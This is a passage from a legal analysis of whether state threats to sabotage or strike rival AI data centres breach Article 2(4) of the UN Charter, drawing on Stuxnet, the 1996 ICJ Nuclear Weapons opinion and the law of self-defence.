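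Their conclusion is probably right for ordinary poisoning, but some governments would apply a lower threshold. As CCDCOE notes, France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that an operation without physical effects may be force if it is serious enough, and Italy has not ruled this out for operations that interrupt essential services. Buchan finds that a growing number of states take this view. He thinks that impairing computer systems, or altering or deleting data, can be force because states now depend so heavily on them. He excludes purely economic harm, such as a stock market crash, because he thinks the purpose of Article 2(4) is to prevent violence. Norway, however, has said that digital sabotage causing widespread economic effects and destabilisation may be force.

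On any of these views, the harm must be considerable. Buchan argues that Article 2(4) covers only sufficiently serious acts, although other scholars read it as a ban on all force, however slight. Poisoning a dataset so that one company's chatbot gets worse at arithmetic would not meet Buchan's standard, and is probably not force at all.

### Stuxnet and physical damage by code

Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at an Iranian nuclear plant. Most observers believe that the United States and Israel created it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of a training run to Stuxnet. Both are secret and meant to slow a programme without an open confrontation, but the comparison is legally misleading because corrupting a training run does not normally break machines, as Stuxnet did.

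The Tallinn experts regarded Stuxnet as a use of force. Delerue (2014), in *Cyber Operations and the Prohibition of the Threat of Force*, and later Corn and Jensen point out that no state has done so. In a later book, Delerue (2020) found that no state or international organisation had ever publicly and unequivocally described any cyber operation as a use of force.

That silence is weak evidence that states think such sabotage is lawful. The victim of a covert attack may not be able to prove who did it, or may not want to admit how well it worked, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet. But without such statements, the case for treating Stuxnet as force rests on analogy and expert opinion rather than on state practice. The analogy is strong. If agents had entered the plant and blown up the same centrifuges, the damage to the machines would have been no greater, and few lawyers would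 hesitate to call it force.

Delerue also considers whether Stuxnet was a threat. He thinks that depends on whether its creators meant to show Iran that they were ready to use force or only to delay the country's nuclear programme, and the evidence does not settle this. An openly declared policy of sabotage would remove that doubt, because the state would have announced its intention in advance.

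### Two attacks on the same data centre

Suppose a company is training a large model in a data centre in its home country, and a rival state declares that it will stop the training by cyber means. Whether the threatened act is force depends on what the cyber operation would do to the data centre.

In one version, the rival threatens to corrupt the training run by having its hackers alter the model's weights, so that weeks of computation produce a poor result. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, explains why this damage may not last. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can restart or return to the last good version. The operation is highly intrusive, and a state would be behind it, but the company would lose only time and money. NATO's list of factors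 includes whether the effects can be reversed, and here they mostly can. The threat is very probably not a threat of force.

In the other version, the rival threatens to wreck the cooling plant or burn out the chips. The code would run pumps until they failed, or override the safeguards that stop the chips overheating. The company would have to buy and install new equipment, as it would after a bombing, and the harm would be immediate, direct and easy to measure. On the Tallinn approach the threatened act is force, so the threat falls under Article 2(4).

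MIRI's essay argues that even attacks on hardware would probably only slow a rival down. Stuxnet probably affected just 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If that is right, it is a reason to doubt that MAIM would deter anyone, but it does not help the threatening state's legal case, because bombing a factory is a use of force even if the owner will rebuild it.

Switching off the cooling without damaging it falls between the two. Chips normally shut themselves down before they overheat, so the site would stop working for a while and then recover. A day's outage at a site that only trains models is hard to compare with a military strike, but a long outage at a site that also runs banking or hospital systems is much closer to one, at least for states that accept non-physical harm as force. An attack on the nearby power station would be even more serious if it cut off electricity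 to homes. Norway specifically mentions digital sabotage of power grids, public or private, as possible force.

Three further facts could change the result for the corrupted training run:

- The model may be for military use. France has said that penetrating military systems to compromise its defence capabilities could be force, even without physical damage.
- The rival may threaten to corrupt the model so that it fails after release, for instance while helping to direct air traffic. Physical harm to people would then be part of the threat, and the act would be force.
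- The company may have no usable copy of its work. Deleting the only version of a model is not reversible, and on Buchan's approach deleting data can be force. Corn and Jensen's reasoning points the other way, so this remains open.

The possibility that code meant only to spoil a training run might accidentally damage hardware matters less. Buchan argues that a state can be responsible for using force without intending to, but he accepts that a threat of force requires an intention to use force. A state that has threatened only to slow a project has therefore not threatened to damage its hardware, unless the damage is so predictable that the threat plainly includes it.

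### Strikes, raids and unspecified means

A missile or drone strike on a data centre is force on every view. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes wartime attacks of this kind on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Sabotage by agents on the ground is also force if it destroys equipment on a serious scale. Germany's position paper on the Cyber Policy Portal emphasises an operation's effects rather than its means.

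It is less clear whether a raid to seize chips without firing a shot is force. Buchan thinks that merely sending troops into another country is not force, while other scholars disagree, relying on the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. The disagreement matters little for a declared threat, because a government that announces that its commandos will take over a data centre is also implicitly threatening to use force against guards who resist.

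Many declarations do not specify a method. A government might say that it will stop a rival's project "by any means necessary". Delerue is emphatic that a general threat to resort to force is enough to breach Article 2(4), even if it does not mention the kind of force. Whether the declaration conveys force at all depends on the setting and on the means the state has, as with the word "consequences" in the Guyana–Suriname case.

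The same applies to a state that publishes a ladder of responses. Threatening air strikes on a higher rung is still a threat of force, even if the lower rungs are espionage and data poisoning. MAIM therefore has the same difficulty as any specific red line, because it calls for a clear ladder, and clarity makes a threat of force harder to deny. Whether a state could justify the rungs involving force as self-defence is a separate question.

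### Non-intervention and sovereignty

An act that is not force may still be unlawful. The main alternative ground is the customary rule of non-intervention. Under the 1986 judgment, an act breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*.

Without a treaty limiting AI, a state's decision to develop it almost certainly falls within the area that the rule against intervention protects. Coercion is harder to establish. Corn and Jensen focus on the intended outcome. They think corrupting data might be coercive if the United States did it to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but that carefully designed sabotage could avoid breaching the rule. Kurosaki reaches a similar result from the victim's side, arguing that secretly poisoning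 data does not take away a government's freedom to choose its policy, because the government does not know that anything has happened.

Openly declared sabotage is much closer to the coercion the judges had in mind. A state that announces it will keep ruining a rival's training runs until the rival abandons its project is using sabotage to force a decision about national policy. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations also condemns "attempted threats" against a state's political and economic elements, which gives the threatened government an argument before any sabotage takes place. A state that threatens only reversible cyber sabotage may therefore avoid breaching Article 2(4) but still breach the rule on non-intervention because it made the threat openly.

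The other possible fallback is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its territory, and here governments disagree about whether there is a rule to break. Kurosaki sorts them into three groups:

- France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, treat any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory as a violation.
- The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions.
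- The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

Under the French approach, stealing a model or poisoning its data is unlawful from the moment of entry. Under the Tallinn approach, theft is not a violation if the system keeps working, and hidden poisoning is at best arguably a violation until the model misbehaves. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French position, partly because governments now describe model weights and computing sites as national security assets. The United Kingdom and the United States, however, have not changed their stance.

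Unlike Article 2(4), the sovereignty rule contains no separate ban on threats. A state that declares it will break into a rival's systems would therefore not normally violate sovereignty until it did so. A government that wants to protest such a declaration should first check its own published position on cyber operations. The United Kingdom, for example, could hardly accuse another state of violating its sovereignty by stealing a British company's model while denying that the rule exists.

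## Testing the threat by the force behind it: the 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion

A state that declares it will bomb a rival's data centre has threatened force, but it has not necessarily broken the law. Governments may lawfully warn their neighbours that they will fight back against an invasion. Article 2(4) does not explain how to tell lawful threats from unlawful ones, so lawyers rely on two paragraphs of the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996. The court held that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

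### How the question reached the Court

The request began with the World Court Project, a campaign launched by three private organisations representing doctors, lawyers and peace groups. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), they wanted the Court to review the legal status of nuclear weapons, particularly because of their effects on health and the environment. Their network grew to more than 500 organisations, according to Peace and Health Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026).

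Private groups cannot request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. In May 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war. On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly asked a wider question, whether international law permits "the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance". The Court refused the WHO's request for lack of jurisdiction but answered the Assembly's. It addressed threats only because the Assembly had added them to the question of use that the WHO had raised.

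Twenty-eight states filed written statements, and 22 spoke at hearings in late 1995. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France took part. The United States argued that the question was vague and abstract, and that an answer might undermine progress on disarmament. The judges voted 13 to 1 to answer the question.

Their reply had six parts. The votes come from the United Nations summary.

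| What the judges decided | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule bans their threat or use comprehensively | 11–3 |
| A nuclear threat or use that is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
| A nuclear threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
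| A nuclear threat or use would generally breach the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would do so in an extreme case of self-defence | 7–7, on the President's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith and achieve nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

The general rule that lawyers now quote is in paragraphs 47 and 48 of the reasoning, not in these findings. The finding on Article 2(4) comes closest, but it includes no test for when a threat is contrary to that article.

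### Paragraph 47, sentence by sentence

The Court began paragraph 47 by noting that, to reduce the risk of an unlawful attack, States sometimes signal that they have weapons to use in self-defence against anyone who violates their territory or independence. It did not criticise this ordinary form of deterrence.

The judges then said that whether "a signalled intention to use force if certain events occur" is a threat under Article 2(4) "depends upon various factors". An AI red line fits this description closely. The judges did not list the factors and went on to discuss only one, whether the force would be lawful, so advisers have to look elsewhere for guidance on matters such as credibility.

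Under the 1996 opinion, a state's "stated readiness" to use force is a prohibited threat if using that force would be unlawful. The Court did not require a deadline or proof that the state had decided to act. The arbitrators in the Guyana–Suriname case later relied on this passage of the opinion when they condemned an order from a naval officer who had no instructions to use force.

After giving two examples, the Court restated the rule more broadly. "Threat" and "use" in Article 2(4) "stand together", in the sense that if using force would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is illegal too. The Court's summary sentence is clumsy because it requires a declared readiness to use force to be a use of force that conforms to the Charter, although a declaration is not a use of force. In the French text, which is clearer, a state may lawfully declare itself ready to use force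 only if that use would conform to the Charter. The English text is authoritative, but it makes sense only if it means the same.

In the last sentence of the paragraph, the judges remarked that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had told them it would be lawful to threaten force that it would be unlawful to use.

The paragraph does not settle whether a government that declares it will resist an invasion makes a lawful threat or no "threat" at all in the sense of Article 2(4). The declaration is lawful either way. Smith (2018), in *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force*, summarises the work of Francis Grimal, a British scholar who calls such a statement a "legitimate warning and reminder".

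### A demand to stop building AI

The Court gave two examples of unlawful threats. A state may not threaten force to obtain territory from another state, or to make another state follow or not follow "certain political or economic paths". The French text is slightly stronger because it refers to obliging the other state to take or avoid such a path.

The opinion's example about political and economic paths is its most useful passage for a government whose AI project is under threat. Building advanced AI, or allowing companies to build it, is a choice about industry, research and often defence. The words "not follow" cover a demand to abandon the project, and would also cover a demand to limit the size of training runs or admit foreign inspectors, if backed by a threat of force.

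The threatening state will probably answer that it does not care about its rival's economy and is only protecting its own security. Its demand would still fall within the Court's example, which has no exemption for security reasons. But the target cannot win just by calling its project economic. The Court introduced its examples with "Thus", which shows that they illustrate the test and do not replace it. A government that tells an invader to withdraw or face a counter-attack is also using a threat to change another state's policy, and its threat is lawful because the counter-attack would be lawful self-defence. The example establishes that wanting a rival to give up a policy does not by itself justify a threat of force, and that the threatening state still needs a right to use the force.

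### Whether possession is a threat

Some states argued before the Court that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. In paragraph 48 the Court accepted that possession may justify the inference that a state is prepared to use its weapons, but it did not treat possession as unlawful in itself. It asked whether the particular use of force the state envisaged would be directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence or against the UN's Purposes. If the state intended the weapons for defence, the Court asked whether using them would "necessarily violate" the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

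The word "necessarily" makes paragraph 48's standard easier to meet than paragraph 47's. Paragraph 47 requires a declared use of force to conform to the Charter, while under paragraph 48 a defensive posture fails only if the state could not carry it out lawfully. The difference is reasonable if paragraph 48 is about states that have weapons and a general policy of deterrence, and paragraph 47 is about states that have announced what they will do and when. On that reading, an explicit AI red line comes under paragraph 47, the stricter of the two.

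Most of the scholars in Smith's survey who discuss possession reach a similar conclusion. Grimal holds that a state does not breach Article 2(4) by developing or possessing nuclear weapons, and that withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not in itself a threat of force. He is less sure about serious and persistent breaches of that treaty. Sturchler thinks states may acquire any quantity of weapons unless a treaty forbids it, and that a refusal to disarm is more likely to be a matter for the Security Council as a threat to the peace. Context can change the conclusion. The EU's fact-finding mission on the 2008 war in Georgia counted Georgia's purchases of new weapons as part of an unlawful threat, together with its air surveillance over the conflict zone and its exchanges of fire.

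The logic of the 1986 judgment also implies that building powerful AI is not in itself a threat of force. Possessing AI is weaker evidence of readiness to use force than possessing nuclear warheads, because the same data centre may train a military model one month and a commercial one the next. A government therefore cannot justify a red line by saying that the rival's project was already a threat under Article 2(4). Likewise, that government's possession of missiles or malware that could destroy a data centre is not a threat until it signals that it may use them.

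### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The comparison suggests a legal argument that if states may threaten to destroy whole cities, surely they may threaten to destroy a few data centres.

The Court never held that nuclear deterrence is lawful. It said that it did not intend to "pronounce" on the policy, and noted only that a number of states had followed it for decades. Burroughs (2024) recalls in *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats* that the United States had told the judges they could not separate deterrence from the legality of using the weapons. Reinicke, in *The Nuclear Question*, explains the Court's reticence by the likely effects of a ban. States that respect international law would have had to give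 up credible nuclear threats, while less scrupulous states would have ignored the ruling and exploited their advantage. This explanation is plausible, but Reinicke infers it from the judges' references to deterrence, and they did not give it as their reason.

Even if nuclear deterrence is lawful, an AI red line differs from it in what triggers the response. Nuclear powers usually threaten to respond to an attack. According to *'All Options Are on the Table'* (Cormier and Hood, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment also published, some states would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while others would also use them in response to chemical, biological or conventional attacks, or any attack on their "vital interests". An AI red line threatens a response to training a model or finishing a building. Paragraph 47 of the opinion opens with weapons that a state keeps for self-defence,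 and a promise to strike a rival that has attacked nobody does not fit that description.

A better nuclear comparison is a threat meant to stop a weapons programme. In January 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test, the United States flew a B-52 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons, over South Korea with two fighter escorts. It said the flight was a response to North Korea's "recent provocative action". Cormier and Hood conclude that this was a threat in breach of Article 2(4). They argue that self-defence could not excuse it because the nuclear tests were neither an armed attack on South Korea nor evidence that one was imminent. No court has considered the episode, and others might see the flight as reassurance for an ally. But if their reasoning is right, it applies at least as strongly to a threat to stop a training run, which is further from an attack than a nuclear test is.

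### The question of survival

The closest vote was on point E of paragraph 105(2). The Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally breach the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide about the extreme case of a state defending itself when its "very survival" is at stake. The seven judges who voted against this finding did so for different reasons. Three of them (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists. Judge Higgins objected that the Court had in effect declared that the law had no answer, leaving open whether a use contrary to humanitarian law could still be lawful. President Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the finding, replied in a separate declaration that the Court was giving no signal "either way".

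The Court also did not explain why its finding covers threats. In paragraph 97 it expressed doubt only about the use of nuclear weapons in such a case, but in the final paragraph it extended that doubt to threats.

The opinion would give little support to a government that claimed its survival was at stake because it expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence. The Court was discussing a state already entitled to defend itself, and in paragraph 96 it linked the right to survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". The Court left open whether nuclear weapons, with their blast and radiation, could ever comply with the law of armed conflict in such an emergency, but that question does not arise for an ordinary missile aimed at a data centre. All fourteen judges also agreed that a nuclear threat contrary to Article 2(4) is unlawful if it fails the requirements of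 Article 51. If fear for survival were enough without an armed attack, each government could decide for itself when the ban on force applied.

### Whether the judges needed the test

Lawyers often give less weight to remarks that a court did not need to make to decide a case. A state accused of making an unlawful threat could argue that paragraph 47 is such a remark, because the general test does not appear in the Court's formal reply.

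The Court anticipated part of this objection in paragraph 104, where it said that its reply rested on all its reasoning and that grounds missing from the final paragraph kept "all their importance". The General Assembly had also asked about threats, so the judges could hardly answer without some view of when a threat is unlawful. But paragraph 47 covers every kind of force, and they only needed to address nuclear weapons. They also argued the point briefly, relying mainly on the fact that Article 2(4) bans threat and use together.

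The silence of the nuclear powers is better evidence for the test than the Court's brief reasoning, though weaker than express agreement would be. In 1995 the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France were defending policies that depend on threats, so they had the most to lose from the test. According to the Court, none of them proposed a looser rule. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (2021) treats the ban on nuclear threats as customary law in the same terms as the ban on nuclear force. An adviser can safely start from the 1996 test.

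### "For whatever reason" and the laws of war

A strike breaks the Charter if the state has no right to use force. Even a strike in self-defence may break international humanitarian law, which governs fighting and protects civilians. If the phrase "for whatever reason" includes humanitarian law, a state under attack would violate Article 2(4) by threatening to destroy a purely civilian data centre in the attacker's country.

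Burroughs favours this broad reading, but the text of paragraph 47 does not clearly support it. In the following sentence the Court required only conformity "with the Charter". It dealt with humanitarian law in paragraph 78, where it said a threat to use weapons in breach of that law "would also be contrary to that law". The judges would hardly have needed to add this if such a threat already violated Article 2(4). The better reading is that paragraph 47 concerns the Charter and paragraph 78 adds a separate rule.

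Paragraph 78 is the weaker of the two. According to Cormier and Hood, the international lawyer Gro Nystuen finds no legal basis for it in humanitarian law, which expressly bans only two kinds of threat in wars between states. These are threats that there will be no survivors and threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Burroughs, who defends the Court, concedes that its basis for paragraph 78 is unclear and that the principle is hard to find in treaties or earlier cases. The International Law Commission treats a threat as a wrong in itself where a rule specifically prohibits threats.

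Burroughs defends the paragraph with a thought experiment. If a government made a specific and credible threat to use biological weapons or commit genocide, few people would accept that the threat was lawful just because no treaty mentions it. On this view, the two express bans are examples of a wider principle that a state may not threaten what it may not do. The argument is attractive, but it is better evidence of what the law ought to be than of what states have accepted. Cormier and Hood say that many commentators have adopted the Court's view uncritically, and that very little state practice confirms it.

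The dispute rarely affects a red line that a state declares in peacetime, because the threatened strike would already be unlawful under the Charter. In wartime it can determine whether the threat is lawful, if the state making the threat has a good claim to self-defence. The adviser then has to find out whether the data centre serves the enemy's armed forces, since the Court called the protection of civilians and civilian objects a "cardinal" principle.

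### Threats that leave out the details

The 1996 test judges a threat by the force behind it, but governments seldom describe that force precisely. In November 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman said that the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required. When reporters asked about the atomic bomb, he replied that this included "every weapon we have". In a September 2022 speech about four Ukrainian regions that Russia claimed, President Putin said that Russia would use all the weapons available to it to defend its territory. Cormier and Hood find that neither statement is detailed enough to determine whether the force would have complied with humanitarian law.

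They see three ways to deal with such threats:

- give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and assume the force would be lawful
- assume it would be unlawful unless the threat clearly shows otherwise
- treat the threat as too general for humanitarian law to assess

They do not choose between the first two options, but they find the last somewhat unsatisfactory because Truman and Putin were each addressing a particular enemy during a war.

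Vagueness causes less trouble when the test is applied to AI projects under the Charter. If the rival has attacked nobody and the Security Council has authorised nothing, an air strike, a commando raid and a destructive cyberattack are all very likely to be unlawful, so the adviser does not need to know which of them the government has in mind. Details matter if some forcible responses would be lawful and others excessive, as when a state threatens an unspecified response to a future attack. In Smith's account, Grimal presumes that a threat is unlawful and leaves it to the threatening state to justify it. That approach is sensible for these cases because the threatening state can clarify its own words.

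Referring to self-defence does not always make a threat lawful. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin warned that "any potential aggressor" who attacked Russia directly would face defeat and "ominous consequences". The warning was conditional on an attack, but Cormier and Hood consider it unlawful because it implied a nuclear response to any attack, however small.

Cormier and Hood also argue that Article 2(4) covers only threats against a specific state, so most nuclear deterrence policies fall outside it because governments address them to the world at large. A policy that responds to concerns about one particular state might still be covered. On this reading, a government might try to stay within the law by threatening to destroy any data centre, anywhere, that exceeds a certain size.

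The Court's reasoning gives this gap little support. In paragraph 48 the judges discussed deterrence policies in general and asked what force a state envisaged, without requiring it to have named a target. Burroughs argues that standing doctrines can be focused and credible even when a government states them outside a crisis. Cormier and Hood themselves looked beyond the words "any potential aggressor" and found that Putin was threatening NATO's members. An adviser can likewise look beyond the wording of an AI red line that names no country.

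### Whether the test is too strict

James Green and Francis Grimal accept the 1996 test as a starting point but think that applying it directly could produce "absurd results". A threat usually does less harm than the force it describes, so they see no reason to limit both equally. A state that expects an imminent attack too small to count as an armed attack could not lawfully use force under Article 51. Under the test, it could not threaten force either, although a warning might prevent the violence. Green and Grimal would sometimes allow the warning if its only purpose was to deter. They cite South Korea's threat of retaliation in 2010, after North Korea had shelled Yeonpyeong Island. They also object that judging a threat by the proportionality of future force requires "impossible" calculations before any fighting starts.

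Their more flexible rule would still not make most AI red lines lawful. They consider defensive threats unlawful if the danger is not imminent, and a half-built data centre would not meet that test.

Romana Sadurska's 1988 article would help more. Sadurska argued that a threat should be unlawful only if its results resemble those of unlawful force, for instance by endangering peace. In Sadurska's view, states tolerate threats that protect their security, as long as the threats do not violate the target's internal self-determination. A supporter of MAIM could say that a red line is a peaceful way to prevent a reckless race. But the Court later judged threats by whether the threatened force would be lawful, and no state asked it to judge them by their results. Smith adds that it is notoriously difficult to prove that a threat made conflict less likely. A demand that a country give up a major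 technology might also fail Sadurska's condition about self-determination.

Dino Kritsiotis, another scholar in Smith's survey, points out that states have sometimes treated threats as a welcome alternative to war. Sturchler answers that governments keep quiet about threats for many political reasons, so their silence is not consent. The Court's approach is also more practical, because on the day of a threat a legal adviser can assess whether the threatened strike would be lawful, but nobody can yet know whether the threat will keep the peace.

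### The opinion after thirty years

The opinion's anniversary in July 2026 brought new commentary, most of it about nuclear weapons. In the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026), Jana Baldus cites Putin's threats over Ukraine and President Trump's remarks during the war in Iran. Baldus argues that governments cannot dismiss such statements as political messaging, because their legality depends on the force behind them, and that states without nuclear weapons should object to them even when an ally makes them. That advice is sound for any threat of force. Baldus also says that the opinion leaves little room for nuclear threats, but this stronger claim depends on the disputed link with humanitarian law.

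Campaigners still disagree about whether the opinion gave them the result they wanted, according to the Peace and Health Blog. In 1996 the judges avoided the question of whether nuclear deterrence is legal. A series of anniversary webinars devoted a session to that question, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Emerging Risks, Emerging Legal Frameworks* (2026). Hood and Cormier's *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (2024) still describes the legal status of nuclear threats as uncertain.

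At an anniversary event in The Hague, Škiljan drew attention to the International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms (*30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*, 2026). The list includes the basic rules of humanitarian law and the prohibition of aggression, but not the ban on threats of force. It confirms how important the humanitarian rules are but does not settle whether threatening to break them is itself a breach.

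The G20, a group of major economies that includes several nuclear powers, has given the clearest political support for linking threat and use. Its leaders declared in Bali in 2022 that the "use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible", and Burroughs notes that they repeated this in New Delhi in 2023. Like the Court, they condemned the threat together with the use, but only for nuclear weapons, so a government cannot rely on their declaration if a rival threatens its data centres with conventional missiles.

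## Asking whether self-defence covers the threatened strike

A government that threatens to destroy a rival's data centre will usually claim self-defence. Under the 1996 test, that claim justifies the threat only if self-defence would justify the strike. The adviser therefore has to assume that the rival has crossed the red line and the missiles are ready to launch, and ask whether Article 51 would allow the strike.

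### What a state must show

Self-defence requires an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Green and Grimal (2011), in *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense Under International Law*, explain how lawyers usually understand these two conditions. Force is necessary if the state has tried peaceful means or could not reasonably be expected to. Proportionality depends on how much force the state needs to stop the attack, so a lawful response may be larger than the attack. The right to respond ends when the attack and its effects, such as an occupation, have ended.

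The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that necessity and proportionality apply to self-defence whatever weapon a state uses. An attack therefore does not make every data centre in the attacker's country a lawful target. A state under missile fire could probably justify striking a data centre whose computers guide the missiles, because the strike would weaken the attack. It could hardly justify destroying a site that only trains a commercial chatbot, so a threat to destroy that site would be unlawful even if the other state had attacked first.

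### Training a model is not an armed attack

The scale-and-effects test also determines whether self-defence covers the threatened strike. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), AI reinforces the trend towards judging cyber operations by their scale and effects, because the intentions behind partly autonomous systems are hard or impossible to establish.

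Training a model uses electricity and produces a very large file of numbers. It injures nobody and destroys nothing in another country. A government may fund training or build tanks in the hope of dominating its neighbours, but neither act is an attack on them.

The danger that developers might lose control of a very powerful AI does not change this. A badly run nuclear reactor also endangers neighbouring countries, but running it badly is not an armed attack on them, so Article 51 does not let them bomb it. They may still have a legal complaint about the risk.

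An armed attack can begin once a state uses the model against another state. If a government sent AI-run malware to wreck a country's power stations, and patients died when hospitals lost electricity, the victim could argue that the scale and effects matched those of a bombing. The attack would be the malware operation, and the training run, perhaps months earlier, would have been preparation for it. Lawyers disagree about how early in such preparations a state may strike.

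### How close the attack must be

The disagreement goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamship that carried supplies to rebels in Canada, then under British rule. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the ship. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in an 1841 letter that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the response must not be unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers still quote the letter as the classic statement of when a state may strike first.

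The Charter made Webster's rule uncertain, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. Others argue that the word "inherent" in the same article preserves the older custom, so a state may use anticipatory force against an attack that is about to happen. The International Court of Justice declined to take a position in 1986 and 2005. Green and Grimal also leave the question open, but they find that lawyers who accept anticipatory force generally require the expected attack to be both grave and imminent.

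Force against a more distant danger is preventive force, and very few lawyers accept it. Green and Grimal call this "preemptive" force, but many writers use that term for force against an imminent attack, so an adviser should check what each author means before quoting.

The closest precedent for a strike on a data centre is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel told the Security Council that it had waited until "the eleventh hour", but other governments almost universally condemned the strike. Most said the danger to Israel was not imminent, while some, including the Soviet Union, rejected any right to use force against a mere threat. Israel's claim of self-defence failed on either view. A similar claim about an AI project would be even weaker, because a reactor of that kind had one obvious military use, producing material for bombs, while a data centre has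 many uses, most of them civilian.

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a wider right to act against a danger even if "uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. According to Green and Grimal, neither states nor scholars generally accepted this, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes more than a hundred states, rejected it outright. The position had not changed much by 2026. Lysina's *Preventívny útok* (2026) examines Israel's 1967 war, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the campaigns against Islamic State, and concludes that preventive attack remains outside the lawful use of force. It adds that new technology is putting pressure on the idea of imminence.

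An AI project can count as part of an imminent attack only if there is evidence that someone has decided to attack. Suppose reliable intelligence shows that a rival's armed forces will disable a country's missile-warning radars next week, using a model now in its last days of training. A lawyer who accepts anticipatory force could defend a strike on the data centre training the model. The size of a training run, however alarming the run may be, is not evidence of such a decision.

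### The date of the threat and the date of the strike

A threat raises a timing problem that a strike does not. On the strictest view of the 1996 test, a state could threaten force only after an armed attack, because only then would force be lawful. So a peaceful country could not warn its neighbours that it would resist an invasion. Green and Grimal suggest that a threat made before any attack can be lawful if the threatened force would become lawful once the attack took place. The European Union's mission on the 2008 war in Georgia agreed that Article 51 should not prohibit a threat narrowly meant to deter an attack.

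The legality of a declared threat therefore depends much less on its date than on the act that would trigger the strike. A government may lawfully say in peacetime, years in advance, "If you fire missiles at us, we will destroy the computers that guide them." But if it threatens the same strike should the other state finish training a model, it breaks Article 2(4) on the day it makes the threat, because finishing a model gives nobody a right to use force.

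| Red line in the declaration | Would self-defence cover a strike on the rival's data centre? |
|---|---|
| The rival invades or fires missiles | Yes, if the strike is necessary and proportionate |
| The rival uses AI for a cyberattack as destructive as a major bombing | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The rival is about to launch such an attack | Disputed; yes if the law allows anticipatory force |
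| The rival carries out a minor cyberattack | No, because it is not an armed attack |
| The rival steals a model or military secrets | No |
| The rival starts a training run above a stated size | No |

Vague wording can put one declaration in several rows of this table. "We will strike if your AI threatens our security" could refer to a missile attack or to a successful product launch. A government that means only a missile attack should specify that in its declaration.

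States seldom withdraw their threats, and Green and Grimal doubt that the law requires them to, even after the danger has passed. A condition often makes withdrawal unnecessary, since a threat to act "if you attack" has no effect as long as nobody attacks. A lawful deterrent warning can therefore remain in place for decades. An unlawful red line also remains until the government drops it, keeping the rival under pressure.

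### A looser rule for defensive threats

Green and Grimal argue that a threat can itself be an act of self-defence, and that the conditions for threatening force should be looser than those for using it. They find some support in two cases. In Corfu Channel, Britain had sent warships past the Albanian coast with their crews at action stations, after an Albanian battery had fired on British ships. The judges accepted that Britain meant to show enough force to stop Albania from firing again, but still found no violation of Albanian sovereignty. In 2004 Israel justified its separation barrier in the occupied Palestinian territory as self-defence. The judges rejected the plea because the danger came from inside territory that Israel controlled. They did not object that a wall is not a use of force.

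These are hints rather than rulings, and Green and Grimal call their own discussion speculative. States promise to use force in self-defence later, as Iran did in 2007 when it discussed its response to possible American air strikes, but they do not describe the threats themselves as acts of self-defence.

Under their proposal, a state could answer any actual use of force with a threat, including a minor clash for which Article 51 gives no right to strike back. It could answer an imminent armed attack in the same way. They exclude more distant dangers because a state that has time can try lawful alternatives first.

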